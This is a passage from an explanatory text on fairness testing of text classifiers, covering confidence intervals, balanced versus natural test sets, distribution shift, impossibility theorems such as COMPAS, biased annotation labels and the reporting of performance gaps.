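Showing that a gap is tolerable takes more data than detecting one. If two groups both have a true TPR of 0.8, a tester needs about 1,350 positives in each for an 80 percent chance that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within ±5 points.

When the data are inconclusive, someone still has to decide whether to approve the system. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules for a system that has to reach a minimum score for every group. An optimist approves it unless the data show that some group's score is too low, and a pessimist approves it only if the data show that every group's score is high enough. Suppose the minimum TPR is 70 percent and the system finds 20 of a group's 30 positives. The interval they use runs from 53 to 81 percent. Because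 this range includes 70 percent, only the optimist would approve the system. Under the optimist's rule, a company may prefer not to collect more data about a group that its system serves badly. The pessimist's rule gives the company a reason to collect more, but can delay approval of a system that works well for everyone.

If the tester can't collect more data, publishing the raw counts still helps. A result such as "9 of 15 female surgeons found" is too uncertain to support a conclusion alone, but other testers can add their own counts for the same system and task until the interval is narrow enough to support one.

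## What a measured gap does and does not show

A tester who has ruled out chance still has to interpret the gap. The invented nurse classifier was 35.5 points more precise for women on one test set and 17.4 points less precise for women on another, even though its TPR and FPR were the same on both. Researchers disagree about which kind of test set is right.

### Balanced or natural

Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets because they think data for measuring bias should be as unbiased as possible. The argument for natural sets is that they show the errors people will encounter in practice.

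Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found that hate speech filters scored much lower on random tweets than on existing test sets. They drew random samples of the tweets posted on September 21, 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, and had three people label each tweet. On average, only 0.7 percent were hateful. The team then scored filters available in 2024 by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. The filters averaged 87.2 percent on the handwritten sentences of HateCheck, 40 percent on earlier research datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets.

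Part of that drop comes from the low base rate, because average precision falls when a class is rare. Harder cases also contributed, because the filters often confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones. These outnumbered hateful tweets in every sample, by 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

Countries differed as well. Perspective's average precision was 42.9 percent on tweets from India, where 1.7 percent were hateful, and 9.1 percent on tweets from Kenya, where 0.2 percent were. Suppose a filter had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01 in both countries. On 20,000 tweets from each, it would produce these results:

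| | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 340 | 40 |
| Hateful tweets flagged | 272 | 32 |
| Other tweets flagged | 197 | 200 |
| Precision | 58% | 14% |

This filter treats similar tweets the same way, so a balanced test set would show no gap. Harmless tweets from Kenya are no more likely to be removed than harmless tweets from India. But about six in seven of the flagged tweets that a Kenyan moderator reviews will be mistakes, which a balanced set would not reveal. Base rates can't explain all the differences between countries, however. Another filter reached 30.9 percent in Nigeria, where only 0.3 percent of tweets were hateful.

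A balanced test set therefore helps to show whether a system treats like cases alike, while a natural one shows who is affected by its errors in use. The group with more errors can differ between the two sets, even if only missed cases are counted. The invented classifier misses 10 percent of female nurses and 30 percent of male ones. In the natural pool of 1,000 female and 100 male nurses, it misses 100 women and 30 men. In a balanced pool with 500 of each, it misses 50 women and 150 men. A job agency needs the natural counts to know how many nurses will miss out, while a developer checking whether the classifier is worse at recognising men as nurses needs the balanced counts or just the two rates.

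Orgad and Belinkov's argument is sound for the developer's question but weaker as a general rule, because a test set in which most nurses are women may accurately reflect nursing. However, the proportions in a natural set may differ from those in the data the system will be used on. The occupation biographies, for example, came from web pages, and an agency's applicants could have a quite different mix of jobs and genders.

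### When the best possible system has a gap

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness even when a natural test set matches the real population perfectly. The best possible predictor, which gives each case exactly the probability that the available information supports, generally still performs unequally across groups when their data differ. How the data differ determines which scores will show a gap.

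Under *covariate shift*, the mix of texts differs between groups, but the same text is equally likely to have a given label in each group. Suppose a classifier has to use biographies to find the nurses among 1,000 women and 1,000 men. For both women and men, 90 percent of those whose biographies describe clinical work in detail are nurses, compared with 20 percent of the rest, whose biographies are vague. But 600 of the women have detailed biographies, and only 200 of the men do. The most accurate rule is to label everyone with a detailed biography a nurse and everyone else not a nurse.

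| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 620 | 340 |
| Nurses found | 540 | 180 |
| TPR | 87% | 53% |
| FPR | 16% | 3% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 82% |

The TPR gap is 34 points, yet no classifier could be more accurate with the same information. To find more of the male nurses without raising more false alarms, a developer would need longer biographies.

Under *label shift*, people in the same class write alike, but the class is more common in one group. Suppose half the women and a tenth of the men are nurses, and the phrase "patient care" occurs in 50 percent of nurses' biographies and 10 percent of everyone else's, regardless of gender. A classifier that predicts "nurse" whenever the phrase appears has a TPR of 50 percent and an FPR of 10 percent for both genders. Its precision is 83 percent for women and 36 percent for men.

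A classifier can be more accurate if it also uses each person's gender. A man with the phrase in his biography has only a 36 percent chance of being a nurse, so the best guess is that he isn't one. If the groups are the same size, labelling only the women with the phrase as nurses raises overall accuracy from 78 to 80 percent, but it lowers the TPR for men from 50 percent to zero.

This example shows the limits of using the best possible predictor as a standard. Even when the most accurate classifier cannot avoid a gap, that gap can mean that no male nurse hears about a job. Pfohl and colleagues restrict their argument to uses where accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and they warn that even accurate models can do harm.

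They also describe two shifts that are harder to separate. Under *outcome shift*, the correct label for the same text depends on the writer's group, as when a reclaimed slur is friendly from a member of the group it targets and abusive from an outsider. Under *presentation shift*, a class is equally common in both groups, but the groups express it differently, as when speakers of two dialects use different words to express joy. In both cases, neither the texts nor the gold labels alone can explain a gap.

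### Comparing a group with a matched population

Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that separates some of these causes. Like standardisation, it uses weights, but it leaves the group's own data alone and reweights the whole population to resemble the group. The tester chooses a control variable V, such as the kind of text, and calculates

T = the group's score − the score of the matched population

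Each example's weight is the group's share of the examples with the same value of V. In the covariate shift example, men account for 200 of the 800 detailed biographies and 800 of the 1,200 vague ones, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.67. The weighted population then has the men's mix, with 20 percent detailed biographies, and its accuracy is 82 percent, the same as the men's. T is therefore zero, and the mix of biographies explains why men score below women. No weight can exceed 1, which prevents a few rare examples from dominating the result.

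The right control variable depends on the type of shift. For a classifier that doesn't use group membership, controlling for the texts removes the gap under covariate shift, and controlling for the gold labels removes it under label shift. The tester can also control for the system's own score to check sufficiency, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of belonging to the class in every group.

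The team tried the method on California census records for 2013 to 2018, which are tables rather than texts. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people who did, called the base rate, ranged from 20 percent for Hispanic people to 50 percent for White people. The other task was to predict whether a person with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. Its base rates ranged from 29 percent for Asian people to 51 percent for Black people.

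In the income task, controlling for characteristics such as occupation, education and working hours explained much of the difference between groups, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions only slightly. In the insurance task, similar controls generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. The recorded characteristics apparently predict the insurance outcome differently for different groups, so a single rule fits some groups badly.

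One result for income suggests a different problem. The model's scores were miscalibrated for a small category that combined Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity to the model did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this category poorly because the category made up only about 1 percent of the data.

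"Explained" is a statistical term here and does not mean "justified". If discrimination keeps people out of well-paid occupations, controlling for occupation puts the effect of that discrimination in the explained part of the gap.

#### A badly fitted model can pass

Another limitation, which Pfohl and colleagues point out, is that the method can't always show whether a group's cases are harder or the model has learned them badly. Suppose a classifier is right about only 30 percent of the biographies that mention midwifery, because its training data contained hardly any. It is equally inaccurate for women and men in these biographies, but nearly all of them are about women. The weighted comparison gives a T of zero and attributes the women's lower accuracy to the mix of texts. That attribution is correct, but the developer could have collected more biographies of midwives for the training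 data.

A tester can tell the two apart by giving the same biographies to people or to a stronger model. If either does much better than the original model, the texts were not inherently hard. If neither does better, the developer probably needs more information about each person.

Dialects cause a related difficulty. The matched population includes the group itself, so if nearly every text in a dialect comes from one group, matching on the text compares the group with itself. T will then be close to zero however badly the system handles the dialect. This is a good reason to follow the recommendation of Pfohl and colleagues to report the weighted comparison alongside the ordinary scores for each group.

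### Why there is always some gap to find

In the covariate shift example, precision was equal but TPR and FPR were not. With unequal base rates, no classifier that finds anyone and raises any false alarms can make all three equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this by rearranging the formula for precision:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

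where p is the base rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same TPR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ, unless precision is perfect. Suppose 10 percent of women and 1 percent of men are nurses, and a classifier has a TPR and a precision of 80 percent for both. Its FPR must then be 2.2 percent for women and 0.2 percent for men.

The result settled part of an argument about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the White defendants had reoffended, so a label that was equally precise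 for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that output probabilities. A short version of the proof uses a toxicity filter and two groups of comments with base rates p and q. If the filter is calibrated in each group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose toxic comments have the same average score s₁ in both groups, and harmless ones the same average score s₀. Then

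p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

q = q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

p − q = (p − q) × (s₁ − s₀)

If the base rates differ, all the conditions can hold only when s₁ − s₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the filter must be perfect, giving every toxic comment a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0.

#### How much the impossibility matters

These proofs concern exact equality, which few testers demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that many classifiers come within a small margin of equality on all three scores if the base rates differ only moderately. For illustration, consider two invented classifiers with the COMPAS base rates. The first makes TPR and precision exactly equal between groups, and the second lets each differ by five points.

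| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, TPR | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| First classifier, precision | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| First classifier, FPR | 31.2% | 19.2% | 12.0 |
| Second classifier, TPR | 67.5% | 72.5% | −5.0 |
| Second classifier, precision | 72.5% | 67.5% | +5.0 |
| Second classifier, FPR | 26.6% | 22.3% | +4.3 |

The second classifier replaces one large gap with three small ones. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who also prove that the conflict returns as the permitted margins shrink towards zero. But a margin in percentage points can be too wide when errors are rare. The nurse classifier with FPRs of 2.2 and 0.2 percent would pass a five-point limit on all three scores, even though it mislabels women who are not nurses 11 times as often as men who are not nurses.

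*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) goes further and proves that passing any finite list of fairness tests cannot certify that a system is fair. If the groups' data differ at all, some other test will detect a difference, even when the base rates are equal. But the paper defines a test very broadly. Comparing how often women's and men's biographies mention gardening would count, though a difference there may harm nobody.

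Finding some gap therefore proves very little, so a tester has to say beforehand which gap would matter and why. Balancing the test set removes the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision only during the test. If a classifier has equal TPR, FPR and precision on a balanced set, its precision will become unequal when an agency uses it on groups of applicants with unequal base rates.

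### When the gold labels are biased

So far we have assumed that the gold labels are correct. If annotators judge one group's texts more harshly, every score that depends on the labels will contain that error.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second.

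They then trained a classifier on each collection. The table gives the results for the first.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets without the label "offensive" that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |

The classifier seems to work better for African American English when judged by accuracy. Its accuracy can be this high despite the false alarms only because at least 88 percent of the test tweets in that dialect were labeled "offensive". The researchers who built the collection found the tweets by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, and 83 percent of the whole collection was labeled "offensive" or "hate speech". These proportions reflect the search and are weak evidence of how people write on Twitter.

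The false alarms show that the classifier exaggerated the annotators' tendency, but they can't show whether the annotators were right. Sap and colleagues tested that separately by having paid workers rate 1,351 tweets, with different workers for each set of instructions. In 42.5 percent of their ratings of tweets in African American English, workers given no information about dialect judged that the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1 percent among workers who saw the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1 percent among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

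The tweets were the same, so the labels depended partly on what the annotators knew. This does not prove the lower figures are correct. Three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The annotators' own views also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a study in which people with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

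The problem extended beyond two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all of them labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

#### Why balancing does not help

Such labels can distort the measured gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts in a dialect are offensive, but the annotators also label 200 harmless ones offensive. They label posts in the standard language correctly. Of the 300 dialect posts labeled offensive, a perfect filter flags only the 100 that really are, so its measured TPR is 33 percent for the dialect and 100 percent for the standard language. It seems to miss abuse in the dialect. A filter that copies the annotators' mistakes has a TPR of 100 percent and an FPR of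 zero for both, so it shows no gap.

Now suppose the tester balances the test set, with 100 posts labelled "offensive" and 100 labelled "harmless" from each variety. About 67 of the dialect posts labelled "offensive" are still harmless, and both filters get the same TPRs as before. The labels are balanced, but only about 33 of the 200 dialect posts are really offensive, compared with 100 of the 200 in the standard language.

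Agreement between annotators can't rule this out, since they may share the same bias. A better check is to have speakers of the dialect relabel a sample from each group without seeing the first labels or the system's answers.

#### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now use language models to label texts, which can reintroduce the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the same 20 messages in African American English and Standard American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9 percentage points. All 19 labeled those versions angry more often, by an average of 15 points.

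Twenty messages are a small sample, and the researcher constructed the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features. But the direction of the difference was very consistent across models from nine developers, so replacing one model with another may not help. Törnberg also warns that the usual check, comparing a small sample of the model's labels with human ones, is unlikely to reveal the bias. If the human annotators have the same bias, the comparison will seem to confirm the model's labels.

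The study also shows that one gap is weak evidence of how models treat a group in general. When first names indicated race, all 19 models rated Black people more employable than White people with the same biography, by 3 points on average. When dialect indicated race, all 19 rated the speaker of African American English less employable, by 31 points. Someone who tested only names could conclude that the models favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily test.

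### What a report has to state

Other people can judge a gap only if they know how the tester measured it. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) ask whether bias measures are "actionable", meaning that their results let someone make an informed decision. Their example is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rank job applicants. Tests showed that it ranked women lower, partly because it penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon first edited the program and eventually abandoned it. But the company had not published the test results, so applicants could not withdraw and regulators could not intervene.

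The team reviewed 146 papers that proposed bias measures, a different set from the 146 that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed. In 25 percent of the papers, the team could not tell what the authors meant by bias, and 47 percent did not mention the measure's intended use. Most papers gave the ideal value of their measure, but only a third of these discussed what that value meant. Fewer than half of the papers discussed reliability at all, though the review's counts differ, with 28 papers in its text and a total of 59 in its table.

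Delobelle and colleagues recommend stating the motivation, the intended use and the kind of bias, linking the numbers to actual harms, and always assessing reliability. A report of a performance gap also needs enough detail for readers to recalculate the result. The table outlines such a report for the invented nurse classifier.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and intended use | A job agency will use the classifier to send vacancies to nurses, and those it misses will not hear about them |
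| Largest tolerable gap, chosen in advance | 5 points in TPR |
| Source of the texts | 20,000 biographies from the agency's own files |
| How the tester assigned groups and gold labels | Gender from the applicant's form, occupation from the professional register |
| Counts for women | 900 nurses found, 100 missed; 270 others wrongly labelled, 8,730 correctly rejected |
| Counts for men | 70 nurses found, 30 missed; 99 others wrongly labelled, 9,801 correctly rejected |
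| TPR with 95% intervals | Women 90% (±2), men 70% (±9), gap 20 points (±9) |
| Precision at the natural base rates | Women 77%, men 41% |
| Precision if 5% of each group were nurses | Women 61%, men 79% |

The entry on gold labels matters as much as the scores. An occupation label taken from a register is easy to verify, but for toxicity labels the report should describe who the annotators were, whether they knew the dialect, and what information about the author the instructions included.

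Publishing both precision results prevents testers from choosing the more convenient one, as long as they explain what each one measures. Readers can also use the counts to recalculate precision for their own situation. For example, if 3 percent of the men at another agency are nurses, the classifier's precision for men there would be about 68 percent, provided that its TPR and FPR stay the same.
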